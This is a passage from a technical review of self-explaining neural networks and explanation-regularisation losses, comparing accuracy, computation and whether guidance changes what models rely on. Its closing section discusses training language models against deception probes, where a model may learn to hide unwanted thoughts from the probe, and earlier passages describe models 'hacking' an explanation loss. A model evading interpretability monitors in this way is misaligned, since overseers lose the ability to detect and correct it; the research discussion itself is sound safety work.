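Wang and colleagues compared the Deep ShapNet with an ordinary convolutional network that had the same number of layers, channels and parameters, and with the best published model at the time.

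| Data set | Deep ShapNet | Comparable network | Best model in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.50% | 99.17% | 99.84% |
| FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 91.95% | 91.68% | 96.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.06% | 79.96% | 99.70% |

The ShapNet was slightly more accurate than the comparable network on all three data sets. This suggests that Shapley modules do not restrict a network of this kind much, but the comparison favours the ShapNet, which performs several times as much computation with the same number of parameters. The other network was also very plain, with no aids to training beyond normalised inputs and randomly cropped images.

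On CIFAR-10, the ShapNet misclassified 17.9% of the images, compared with 0.3% for the best model. The Shapley calculation cannot explain most of this gap, because the comparable network made more errors than the ShapNet. But the ShapNet design makes the gap hard to close. It keeps a slot for every pixel and evaluates each module several times, so large networks require a lot of computation.

For tabular data, Wang and colleagues tested two ordinary networks, one with about as much computation as the ShapNet and one with about as many parameters. They also tested a GAM without interactions.

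| Model | Synthetic data, loss | Yeast, accuracy | Breast Cancer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ShapNet | 0.00337 | 58.5% | 95.9% |
| Shallow ShapNet | 0.00311 | 57.7% | 95.8% |
| GAM | 0.00336 | 59.7% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary network, same computation | 0.00393 | 57.6% | 96.6% |
| Ordinary network, same parameters | 0.00662 | 57.5% | 97.1% |

The differences are small, but these data sets are a weak test. The GAM did best on Yeast and came within 0.2 percentage points of the best result on Breast Cancer, so a model gains little there from interactions between features. A design that handles interactions badly would lose little accuracy on such data.

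The synthetic task has the same problem, although its formula contains an interaction among all 16 features:

output = x₁x₂…x₁₆ + x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₆² + noise

Each feature lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the product is never larger than 0.5¹⁶, or about 0.000015. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, more than 3,000 times as large. No model could learn the product from such data, and the rest of the formula is a GAM.

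The Breast Cancer data set is also small, with 569 records, and Wang and colleagues used a quarter of them for testing. The largest gap between a ShapNet and an ordinary network is 1.3 points, or fewer than two of the roughly 142 test records. Each figure is an average over 50 trained networks, which reduces the effect of random variation in training but not the uncertainty from having so few patients.

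### Lower accuracy in a later test

When Chen and colleagues ran the released ShapNet code for their comparison with HarsanyiNet, they got much lower accuracy on images.

| Data set | Deep ShapNet, original result | Deep ShapNet, later test | Shallow ShapNet, later test | HarsanyiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.50% | 93.85% | 40.18% | 99.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.06% | 73.51% | 20.48% | 89.34% |
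| Yeast | 58.5% | 59.70% | 57.17% | 59.91% |
| Census | not tested | 84.72% | 84.14% | 84.57% |
| TV news | not tested | 82.46% | 79.72% | 82.20% |

On MNIST, the Deep ShapNet trained by Chen and colleagues made about 12 times as many errors as the one in the original paper. They trained each image network ten times and reported the best result, so an unlucky starting point probably doesn't explain the gap. The problem seems specific to images, because the two papers roughly agree on Yeast.

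Training settings are a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues trained for 10 passes through the data on MNIST and 60 on CIFAR-10, with random crops on both and mirrored images on CIFAR-10. They also normalised the MNIST images so that the black background could count as evidence, and the later test may have skipped this. A simple linear classifier gets about 92% of MNIST right, so 93.85% from a deep network suggests that something went wrong in training. The published results do not show which setting was responsible.

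The original figures may therefore show what a Deep ShapNet can achieve under its designers' settings, while the later ones suggest that other users may not easily reach the same accuracy. Until another group reproduces the 82% on CIFAR-10, it is safer to treat it as the top of a range that starts at about 74%.

The loss of accuracy that comes with exact Shapley values is much clearer for the Shallow ShapNet, which reaches only 20.48% on CIFAR-10, about twice the accuracy of random guessing.

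HarsanyiNet also gives exact values and reached 89.34%, so exact values do not require such a large loss of accuracy. Part of its advantage probably comes from the ordinary convolutional layer that processes the image first and from its 512 channels per layer, compared with 128 in the ShapNet.

Chen and colleagues also tested HarsanyiNet on two harder image collections. A pretrained VGG-16 first turned each image into a 14-by-14 grid of features, which HarsanyiNet then classified. On Oxford Flowers-102, which has 102 kinds of flower, this hybrid model reached 95.48% accuracy, compared with 97.9% for a ResNet-50. On COVIDx, a collection of chest images for detecting COVID-19, it reached 96.75%, compared with 96.3% for a network designed for that task. The VGG-16, an ordinary network, did much of the visual processing, and the Shapley values explain only how HarsanyiNet classified the resulting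 features.

### ViaSHAP and ShapPFN on tables of data

The evidence is broader for tabular data. Alkhatib and colleagues compared ViaSHAP on 25 data sets with XGBoost and random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to beat on such data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

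The version of ViaSHAP based on a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) had the best average rank of the seven models. It had a higher AUC than XGBoost on more than half of the data sets, but the difference was not statistically significant. With seven models and 25 data sets, the researchers' test can detect only differences of about 1.8 places or more in average rank. The result therefore rules out a large and consistent disadvantage for ViaSHAP, but not a small one. XGBoost did better on electricity prices, for example (0.973 against 0.930), while ViaSHAP did better on PC2, a data set on software defects (0.827 against 0.646).

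All the models used default settings. Alkhatib and colleagues cite earlier work showing that deep networks usually need more tuning than tree models to perform equally well, so the default settings may have put ViaSHAP at a disadvantage. But developers would tune XGBoost in practice too, and the study does not show which model would do better after tuning.

A second experiment compares ViaSHAP with the same KAN trained without the Shapley loss. ViaSHAP had a higher AUC on 15 data sets, a lower one on 6 and the same on 4, a statistically significant difference. The median gain was only 0.001. The mean gain was 0.019, but it falls to about 0.004 without PC2, a data set on which the ordinary KAN scored 0.458, worse than chance. The Shapley loss therefore does not seem to lower this network's AUC overall, and it may occasionally prevent a training failure.

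The versions based on ordinary multilayer perceptrons did significantly worse than the KAN version, even when they had as many parameters. On Jannis, one of the larger data sets, their AUC varied widely between runs and averaged 0.57, compared with 0.864 for the KAN. The comparison without the Shapley loss covered only the KAN, so these results do not show whether the loss caused the perceptrons' poor performance.

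Making explanations more accurate may also make predictions less accurate. Leaving out the final conversion of scores to probabilities made ViaSHAP's attributions more accurate, but it lowered the AUC on 14 data sets and raised it on 9. The AUC fell from 0.827 to 0.659 on PC2 and from 0.996 to 0.944 on Satellite. Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that the conversion does not significantly affect predictions, but they also report a test that rejected the hypothesis of equal performance.

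Filling in masked features with values from other rows reduced performance more clearly, lowering the AUC on 13 of 14 data sets, for example from 0.936 to 0.875 on Elevators.

On CIFAR-10, ViaSHAP had an AUC of 0.983 with a U-Net, 0.968 with a ResNet-18 and 0.960 with a ResNet-50. Alkhatib and colleagues call this measure accuracy in the text but label it AUC in the results table, so the values are not directly comparable with the accuracy of ShapNets or HarsanyiNet. They give no results for the same networks without the Shapley loss, so the effect of that loss on image classification is unknown.

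Sena and Azevedo make a cleaner comparison for ShapPFN, their tabular foundation model. They trained it and its base model, NanoTabPFN, on the same synthetic tables, then tested both on 45 real data sets.

| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| TabPFN v2, a stronger foundation model | 0.872 |
| Random forest | 0.851 |
| NanoTabPFN | 0.848 |
| ShapPFN | 0.848 |
| ShapPFN trained without the explanation loss | 0.837 |

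Requiring the prediction to be a sum of feature contributions lowered the average score by 0.011. Adding the explanation loss reversed this drop, possibly because the loss also trains the model on partly masked rows, which works like extra training data. Scores on individual datasets changed by more than the average, in both directions. On Wilt, a dataset about diseased trees in satellite images, ShapPFN scored 0.852 and NanoTabPFN 0.927. On tic-tac-toe, where the outcome depends on combinations of squares, ShapPFN scored higher than NanoTabPFN (0.722 against 0.689), but a random forest reached 0.899.

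ShapPFN and NanoTabPFN are small models trained on tables with only a few features. ShapPFN's gap of 0.024 to TabPFN v2 is mostly due to its base model, NanoTabPFN, which has the same gap. Nobody has yet shown that a model as strong as TabPFN v2 could be trained with the explanation loss without becoming less accurate.

### Test accuracy with and without an explanation loss

The table below collects results on ordinary test data. ExpO's errors are mean squared errors, for which lower is better.

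| Explanation loss and data | Measure | Without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapNet ℓ₁ penalty, Yeast | Accuracy | 58.7% | 59.2% |
| ShapNet ℓ∞ penalty, Yeast | Accuracy | 58.7% | 59.2% |
| ShapNet ℓ₁ penalty, Breast Cancer | Accuracy | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| ShapNet ℓ∞ penalty, Breast Cancer | Accuracy | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| ExpO fidelity loss, housing prices | Error | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| ExpO fidelity loss, wine quality | Error | 0.65 | 0.64 |
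| ExpO fidelity loss, release years of songs | Error | 0.583 | 0.557 |
| ExpO fidelity loss, deaths in hospital | Accuracy | 83.0% | 83.4% |
| ExpO one-feature version, deaths in hospital | Accuracy | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| ExpO stability loss, MNIST | Accuracy | 99% | 99% |

Most of the changes in accuracy are too small to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that the unpenalised Deep ShapNet reached 58.5% accuracy on Yeast in one experiment and 58.7% in another, so a gain of 0.5 points is not much larger than the variation between their experiments.

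The result for songs is stronger evidence. That data set has 515,345 examples, and the error fell by about 4% with the full fidelity loss and by 6% with the one-feature version. Plumb and colleagues trained each model 20 times and found both improvements statistically significant. The loss penalises sharp local changes in the predictions, which are often a sign that a model has fitted noise. It can therefore make predictions more accurate as well as easier to explain.

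The way they chose the weight also helps explain why accuracy held up. They tried six weights, from 0.1% to 10% of the main loss, and kept the one that gave the best predictions on validation data. If the extra loss had harmed a model, they would have ended up with a weight close to zero. The chosen weights still made LIME's explanations much more accurate.

Accuracy falls when the weight is too large. Sena and Azevedo measured this on eight validation data sets, along with the cosine similarity between ShapPFN's attributions and KernelSHAP's.

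| Weight of the explanation loss | AUC | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.829 | 0.979 |
| 2 | 0.826 | 0.977 |
| 10 | 0.798 | 0.979 |
| 50 | 0.777 | 0.890 |

Raising the weight on ShapPFN's explanation loss from 1 to 10 lowered AUC by 0.031 without improving the explanations. At 50, both the predictions and the explanations were worse. ViaSHAP's training failed only at weights above about 200, but the two losses have different scales, so their weights are not directly comparable. Introducing ShapPFN's loss gradually over the first 1,200 training steps, rather than applying it in full from the start, slightly improved both predictions and explanations.

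Other methods show the same pattern, including Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty and Erion and colleagues' smoothness prior. On breast cancer data, a normally tuned ExpO model was much more accurate than the self-explaining network. Plumb and colleagues raised ExpO's regularisation weight to lower its accuracy to the network's level.

Losses based on human annotations further reduce test accuracy if the features they forbid help on the test data. Background often helps in ordinary photographs, such as those in Rao and colleagues' experiments, because boats, for example, are usually on water. A drop in ordinary test accuracy may then be what the developer wanted, if it happens because the model stopped using a shortcut that would fail on shifted data.

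Zhao's experiment with early-exit networks, which left accuracy unchanged at one weight, was too small to rule out a modest loss.

### B-cos networks and larger models

B-cos networks, which did well in Rao and colleagues' experiments, offer some evidence on larger image models. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. This sum depends on the lengths of the input and weight vectors and on the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 and multiplies the result by an extra power of the cosine:

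output = (length of the input) × cos × |cos|^(B−1)

With B = 2 and an input of length 1, a perfectly aligned input gives an output of 1. An input with a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.25, whereas an ordinary unit with weights of length 1 would give 0.5. A unit can therefore respond strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, which makes the weights easier to interpret. The units have no bias terms, so for any given input, each layer is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix. The product of these matrices gives the pixel weights used as the built-in explanation.

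The B-cos design restricts each unit but still lets the network shrink its grid and grow to a normal size. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) introduced it in *B-cos Networks*, where they built B-cos versions of several standard image networks and reported similar accuracy to the originals on ImageNet. ImageNet is a much harder test than CIFAR-10, so this result is better evidence that a network can have built-in explanations with little loss of accuracy. The explanations show how the network combined the pixels for one image. They are not Shapley values, and they don't show how the output would change without a given pixel.

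*B-cos LM* (2025) applied the idea to language models. Its method converts a pretrained model and fine-tunes it for a task instead of training a new one from scratch, so the model keeps most of what it has already learned. The converted models performed comparably to ordinarily fine-tuned ones. They are far smaller than today's leading language models, and none of the experiments in this section measured the effect on accuracy or computation at the larger scale.

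### Computation in training and prediction

An explanation loss increases the computation needed for training but usually leaves prediction speed unchanged, whereas a ShapNet needs more computation for every prediction, even if no one reads the explanation.

| Method | Extra computation in training | Extra computation in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ShapNet, two features per module | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
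| ShapNet, four features per module | About 16 times as much | About 16 times as much |
| HarsanyiNet | About twice as much | Very little for the explanation itself |
| ViaSHAP, default settings | 32 masked inputs per example | None |
| ShapPFN, typical settings | 16 masked inputs per example | Very little |
| Penalty on input gradients | Second derivatives | None |
| ExpO fidelity loss | At least one extra input per feature | None, but LIME must still explain each prediction |

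The ShapNet figures follow from the number of evaluations per module. For HarsanyiNet, Chen and colleagues measured 205 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 training data, compared with 107 seconds for an ordinary network of similar size, a ratio of 1.9. On the small Census data set, the ratio was 2.6.

ViaSHAP can be trained with less computation by using one masked input per example, which worked nearly as well as using 32. However, training took longer to converge as the weight of the Shapley loss increased. The computation needed for second derivatives depends on the network and the software. In Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiments, a gradient penalty made training take about four times as long.

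The computation ExpO requires grows quickly with the number of features. The song data has 90 features, so each training example requires at least 90 extra evaluations of the model. The number of operations needed to fit the linear explanation also grows with the cube of the number of features. The one-feature version made each training step about twice as fast on the song data. Plumb and colleagues could train each of their models on an ordinary processor in a few minutes, but computation would be a problem for a large image or language model.

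### Time to explain a prediction

Wang and colleagues timed explanations for an untrained Deep ShapNet with 16 features and for two ordinary networks.

| Explanation method | Deep ShapNet | Ordinary network, same computation | Ordinary network, same parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 20.5 | not possible | not possible |
| DeepSHAP | 46.1 | 83.4 | 8.6 |
| KernelSHAP, 40 samples | 60.8 | 130.0 | 11.5 |
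| KernelSHAP, 77 samples | 72.6 | 201.9 | 13.5 |
| KernelSHAP, default | 598.8 | 789.1 | 142.9 |

The paper gives these times in seconds. They are probably totals for 1,000 explanations, since 20 seconds is implausibly long for a single pass through such a small network.

The ShapNet's built-in explanation was more than twice as fast as applying DeepSHAP to the same network, and 29 times as fast as KernelSHAP with default settings. But a user who has not yet chosen a model has a faster option. Explaining the small ordinary network using KernelSHAP with 77 samples took 13.5 (last column), about a third less than the ShapNet's single pass. In the accuracy tests, an ordinary network with the same number of parameters did slightly worse than the Deep ShapNet on Yeast and slightly better on Breast Cancer. The ShapNet is therefore faster only if the user needs more precise Shapley values than such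 a small sample provides, or wants to penalise the attributions during training.

The best choice also depends on how often people need explanations. Suppose an ordinary network uses one unit of computation per prediction and a ShapNet uses four. KernelSHAP with 77 samples adds about 77 units for each explanation. The ordinary network needs less computation overall if people request explanations for fewer than about 4% (3 / 77) of its predictions. With KernelSHAP's default of 2,080 samples, the threshold falls to about 0.14%. The real thresholds are probably higher, because software can process many samples at once. In the timings for the small network, 52 times as many samples took only 12 times as long.

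ViaSHAP and ShapPFN avoid this trade-off because they provide attributions with little more computation than a prediction alone. The time they save varies widely between data sets. In Sena and Azevedo's tests, ShapPFN was between 88 and about 50,000 times faster than KernelSHAP, with a geometric mean of 1,364. The ratio of their average times is higher, at about 10,000, because two slow data sets account for most of KernelSHAP's average. KernelSHAP needed 4,016 seconds to explain 50 rows of a data set about cars, but 3.5 seconds for one about blood donors. Someone who needs a few explanations for a small table can wait a few seconds for KernelSHAP, while a tool that updates explanations as the user edits a row would benefit from a built-in method.

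## Whether explanation regularisation changes what the model relies on

A network can lower its explanation loss by relying on different features, or by relying on the same ones in a way the chosen attribution method does not detect. The attribution maps improve in both cases, so they cannot show which one happened. If the network still uses a shortcut, the extra training has not fixed the model, and the cleaner maps may lead people to trust it.

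### Different models with the same attributions

An attribution map reduces a whole function to one number per feature, so the same map can come from many functions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied how much this matters in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They considered methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that satisfy both local accuracy, which they call completeness, and linearity. Linearity means that in a model without interactions, each feature must get the attribution that its own function would give it alone.

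Suppose a model without interactions contains the term 4x(1 − x), and x has a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. The term is zero at both, so Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give x an attribution of zero, just as they would if the model didn't use x. But lowering x to 0.5 would raise the output by 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem applies generally to flexible models such as neural networks. Someone who sees only the attributions cannot reliably do better than random guessing at whether a feature affects the output near a given input. The theorem concerns the worst case, but they also found failures on average in tests on eight data sets. They mention a clinical-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the outcome. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then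 running the model repeatedly on suitably changed inputs.

A training loss constrains the model more than a single map does because it covers many training examples. In the example, the attribution of x is zero at x = 1 but 0.96 at x = 0.6. The input gradient at x = 1 is −4, so a gradient penalty would also detect the dependence on x. Still, a loss constrains only the quantity it measures, and a large network has many ways to change that quantity.

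### Guiding text classifiers with highlighted words

The most direct tests of this problem use text classifiers. Annotators highlight the words that justify each label, which together are called the rationale. The explanation loss compares the rationale with an attribution, often the model's attention weights, which come from the forward pass and need no second derivatives.

BERT and similar language models add a special token to the text and classify it from that token's final representation. Averaging the token's last-layer attention weights over the attention heads gives one number per word. If an annotator highlights "hate" in "I hate this movie", the target is (0, 1, 0, 0). If the model's weights are (0.125, 0.375, 0.25, 0.25), their mean absolute difference from the target is 0.31, and training reduces it by shifting attention towards "hate".

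However, the last layer attends to the outputs of earlier layers, not to the original words. Those layers have mixed information between positions, so the position of "hate" may also contain information about "movie". A network could copy information from an unhighlighted word to a highlighted position and then attend only to that position. The loss would be zero even though the prediction still depended on the unhighlighted word. The slots of a Deep ShapNet have the same weakness.

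### Checking with other attribution methods

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether this happens. They trained sentiment classifiers on SST-2, a collection of short extracts from film reviews, and evaluated them on other kinds of reviews as well. They guided the models with one of three attribution methods:

- **Last-layer attention**, which covers a single layer.
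- **Attention rollout**, which combines the attention weights of all layers.
- **Input gradients multiplied by the input**, which also depend on the whole network.

They then examined the models with methods not used in training, including DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through the layers. They measured agreement with the rationales as the probability that a highlighted word scores higher than an unhighlighted one, so a result of 50 is chance level.

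Developers usually choose training settings by classification performance, which can leave the explanation loss high. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also tried constrained training, which minimises the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss close to the lowest value they could reach. The table gives averages over 15 runs. F1 is a classification score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

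| Guided method and training | Agreement, guided method | Agreement, DecompX | F1, SST-2 | F1, Movies | F1, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | not applicable | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Attention, ordinary | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Rollout, ordinary | 27.9 → 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| Gradients × input, ordinary | 50.7 → 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 |
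| Attention, constrained | 35.6 → 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Rollout, constrained | 27.9 → 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| Gradients × input, constrained | 50.7 → 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 |

Guiding attention greatly improved the attention maps but barely changed DecompX's attributions. The attention weights themselves became more plausible only in the top layer. Ferreira and colleagues describe this as "hacking" the explanation loss.

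The guided models nevertheless did slightly better on unfamiliar reviews. Much of the gain on Movies came from fewer bad runs, as the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. A guided model can therefore generalise better without relying more on the highlighted words.

Constrained training with rollout seemed to change what the model relied on, since agreement with the rationales rose for every method tested. Some of this rise could be automatic, because several of the methods use attention weights. But gradients multiplied by the input do not, and their agreement rose from 50.7 to 67.6. The training also lowered F1 on both familiar and unfamiliar reviews. Across individual models, agreement with the rationales did not predict performance on unfamiliar data.

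This is strong evidence against using a guided attention map to show that guidance worked, but weaker evidence that relying on good reasons harms generalisation. The constraint was severe and may have removed useful context that annotators had not highlighted. The study also covers one pretrained model and one task. Later work found that the effect of attention guidance varies considerably between tasks and models, although Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to differ.

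### Random words as a control

If guided models improve because of what the rationales contain, random words should not work as well. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this on sentiment, hate speech and stance detection in *BERT, are you paying attention?*. For each training text, they selected as many random words as the annotators had highlighted, avoiding the highlighted words where possible. They trained versions of BERT and DeBERTa, a related model, with either the highlighted words or the random words as targets.

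Guidance helped most with only 100 or 200 training examples, and guidance based on random words often helped about as much as guidance based on human rationales. Training the models to spread their attention evenly had little effect, so not every constraint on attention helped.

The researchers also used SHAP to explain predictions on up to 100 test texts per data set. Models whose attention agreed better with the rationales did not have SHAP explanations that agreed better with the rationales.

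One possible explanation for the gains is that guidance adds noise to training, which makes it harder for the model to memorise the examples. An experiment tested this by shuffling the labels, so that a model could lower its training loss only by memorising. Without guidance, BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The guided models did not, and their loss curves were similar whether the guidance used human-chosen or random words. This fits the noise explanation but does not prove it, because any strong extra loss can interfere with memorisation, and the experiment does not show that this interference caused the gains on correctly labelled data.

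The control also makes it harder to interpret gains over an unguided model. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) guided the last-layer attention of four language models on 14 versions of six data sets. Average performance improved on six to eight of the 14, depending on the model. The most promising result was for BERT on recognising arguments about topics absent from its training data, where guidance multiplied its F1 by 1.14, compared with 1.01 on familiar topics. The two models that read text only from left to right did not benefit on this task. Guidance towards random words might also have produced some of BERT's gain.

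### A planted shortcut

Human rationales did have an advantage when Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a strong shortcut in a set of 500 film reviews. In some of the reviews, they changed the sentence-ending punctuation to exclamation marks if the review was positive and to question marks if it was negative. They then tested the models on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the pattern reversed.

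The table shows F1 when 75% of the training reviews contained the shortcut. The BERT models used a squared-error loss on attention, and the DeBERTa models used an absolute-error loss.

| Guidance | BERT, unmodified | BERT, reversed | DeBERTa, unmodified | DeBERTa, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Human rationales | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

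The random selection never included the altered punctuation, so the random targets and the human rationales both discouraged attention to it. The extra benefit of human rationales must therefore come from the words they highlight. This is good evidence that guidance can change a model's behaviour, although the advantage was not consistent across loss functions and the results average only three runs.

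Training with human rationales only partly changed what BERT relied on. It became much better at judging unmodified reviews, but when the punctuation pattern was reversed, it still followed the punctuation almost every time. The rationales seem to have taught it to recognise sentiment, but not to stop using the punctuation shortcut. In a separate test with the shortcut in half of the reviews, a larger weight on the explanation loss improved performance on the reversed reviews.

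SHAP did not reflect these improvements, which shows that an unchanged agreement score does not prove that the model's reliance is unchanged. The score may be too coarse. Suppose a review has 20 highlighted words and 80 other tokens, five of which are punctuation marks. If guidance moved the punctuation from the top of the ranking to the bottom, only 100 of the 1,600 comparisons between highlighted and other tokens would change. Agreement would rise by about 6 points out of 100, even though the shortcut had gone from most to least important.

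In a more sensitive check, Ferreira and colleagues compared the full word rankings of guided and unguided models. Under explanation methods not used in training, ordinary attention guidance changed the rankings little more than retraining an unguided model from a different random start did.

### Tests of reliance

Four kinds of test can help distinguish a change in reliance from a change in the explanation alone.

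| Test | If the model relies on other features | If only the explanation changed |
|---|---|---|
| Apply an attribution method not used in training | Its attributions change too | Its attributions stay about the same |
| Remove or alter the penalised features | Predictions change less than before | Predictions change as much as before |
| Use data on which the shortcut fails | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays low |
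| Train with random annotations | Human annotations work better | Random annotations work about as well |

None of these tests is decisive alone. A random-annotation control can show that the content of the annotations matters, but not which features the model now uses. Testing on shifted data can reveal reliance on a known shortcut. Explanation losses improved performance on such data in several image experiments, which is good evidence that they can change behaviour. But random annotations also improved performance on unfamiliar text, so the two tests work best together.

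Feature removal is the most direct test, but it becomes less informative if training optimises it. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024), in *IvRA*, trained attention-based explanations on two common removal scores:

comprehensiveness = probability with the full text − probability without the highlighted words

sufficiency = probability with the full text − probability with only the highlighted words

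Suppose a classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9. The probability falls to 0.3 without the highlighted words and to 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.6, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

On film reviews, the best sufficiency score from any version of Xie and colleagues' method was 0.040 (lower is better), compared with 0.130 for ordinary last-layer attention. Another version raised comprehensiveness from 0.115 to 0.323. Training can therefore improve these scores, but the losses optimise nearly the same quantities that the scores measure. As with the insertion and deletion losses for images, the scores could improve because the model handles incomplete inputs differently, not because its explanations are more faithful.

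*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) reports explanations that are more faithful and closer to human rationales, in English and Portuguese. The loss trains attention to match the rationales, so closer agreement is expected, and only the gain in faithfulness is evidence about what the model relies on.

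Sufficiency also mixes the quality of a rationale with the accuracy of the model when researchers calculate it for the correct class, as Kamp and colleagues did. They expected low scores to go with correct predictions but often found the opposite. The formula partly explains this. A score of 0.8 is possible only if the full text gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.8, so the prediction must be right. A score of −0.8 requires a probability of at most 0.2, so with two classes the prediction must be wrong.

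### Whether built-in attributions avoid the problem

ShapNet's attributions add up to its prediction, so a network trained with a penalty on them cannot set one to zero without changing the prediction or other attributions. But other attributions can make up the difference, so the model can change without changing which features it uses.

In a Shallow ShapNet, an attribution that is zero at every possible input proves that the feature is unused. When all other features are at their reference values, the attribution equals the feature's whole effect, so the feature has no effect alone. When one other feature is present, the attribution also includes half of the interaction between the two, so that interaction must be zero as well. The same argument rules out larger interactions one size at a time. However, training checks attributions only on the examples in the data, and a zero at a single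 input proves much less. For example, the term 4x(1 − x) is zero at x = 1 but not at x = 0.5.

The argument fails for the last layer of a Deep ShapNet. In the network that produced the explanation (4, 0), feature 2 affects the output even though its final attribution is zero at every input.

A penalty on the first layer could close this gap. The first layer's slots contain exact Shapley values for its own functions. If feature 2's slot is zero at every input, none of those functions depends on feature 2, and no later layer can recover it. In the (4, 0) example, feature 2's first-layer slot is 1, so the penalty would apply. This is a practical advantage of layer-wise attributions over output-level explanations. Wang and colleagues tried a penalty on every layer but did not test for hidden reliance.

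Other built-in explanations can be accurate but uninformative. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) analyses networks that classify a graph (a set of nodes joined by links) from a small part of it, which also serves as the explanation. Training rewards correct predictions and small explanations, so a perfectly accurate network does best by selecting the smallest part that gets the same label as the whole graph.

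Suppose every link in a graph is red. The rules "at least one link is red" and "every link is red" both label the graph positive. Both also label a single red link positive, so that link is the explanation under either rule. A penalty on explanation size therefore cannot distinguish the two rules on this graph, even though they give different labels to a graph with one red and one blue link.

### Explanations as training targets

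Training a model on an explanation makes that explanation weaker evidence of what the model relies on. If a map doesn't highlight a shortcut, that is normally some reason to think the model doesn't use it. But a developer who has trained the model against maps that highlight the shortcut would expect a map without it, whether or not the model still uses the shortcut. A developer could also use such training to produce misleading explanations on purpose.

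The same issue is central to a debate about large language models. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as deception from a model's activations, and then use its output to train the model further. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes the objection of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Training may remove the unwanted thought, but it may also make the thought harder to detect. On this view, developers should train only on a model's final outputs and keep interpretability methods for checking the result.

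Byrnes agrees with the objection for language models, unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect any problematic thought. He makes a tentative exception for systems with separate beliefs and desires, in which the probe reads the beliefs but the reward based on its readings directly changes only the desires. He later added that even such a system could arrive by chance at a deceptive plan that the probe misses, and the reward would then reinforce that plan.

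Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues for settling this question by experiment. All training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for internal activations. He expects training to find whichever solution is easiest to learn. If the model has an acceptable alternative that is easy to learn, evading the probe only needs to be somewhat harder than learning that alternative.

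This would help explain the mixed results for explanation losses. In Ross and colleagues' colour-image experiment, a second rule fitted the data equally well, and the network switched to it. In the sentiment experiments, changing last-layer attention was easier than changing the features behind the prediction. When constrained training with rollout prevented the models from changing only last-layer attention, they relied more on the highlighted words and classified less accurately.

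*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, offers evidence that careful design can help. Goodfire rewarded a language model for avoiding false statements, using a probe that ran on a frozen copy of the model. Training could not change the copy's activations for a given text, so the model could affect its reward only through what it wrote. Goodfire reports that this reduced false statements and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model. Attention guidance lacks this protection because it changes the weights that produce the explanation.

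The result shows that training with a probe does not always ruin the probe, but it concerns one behaviour and one training method. One reader replies to Nanda that developers still need a detector that training has not compromised, because a lack of visible bad behaviour could mean that the model now represents that behaviour differently. Nanda answers that some detectors may survive when others fail, and that researchers should test which ones survive. He is more worried about retraining the probe repeatedly during training, which could eventually leave a model that no probe can read.

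Goodfire proposes training with some interpretability methods and testing with others. The sentiment experiments support this, because DecompX revealed a failure that the guided attention maps hid. But the methods must also differ in what they measure. For example, last-layer attention and its average over several heads would both miss information that earlier layers had moved between words.
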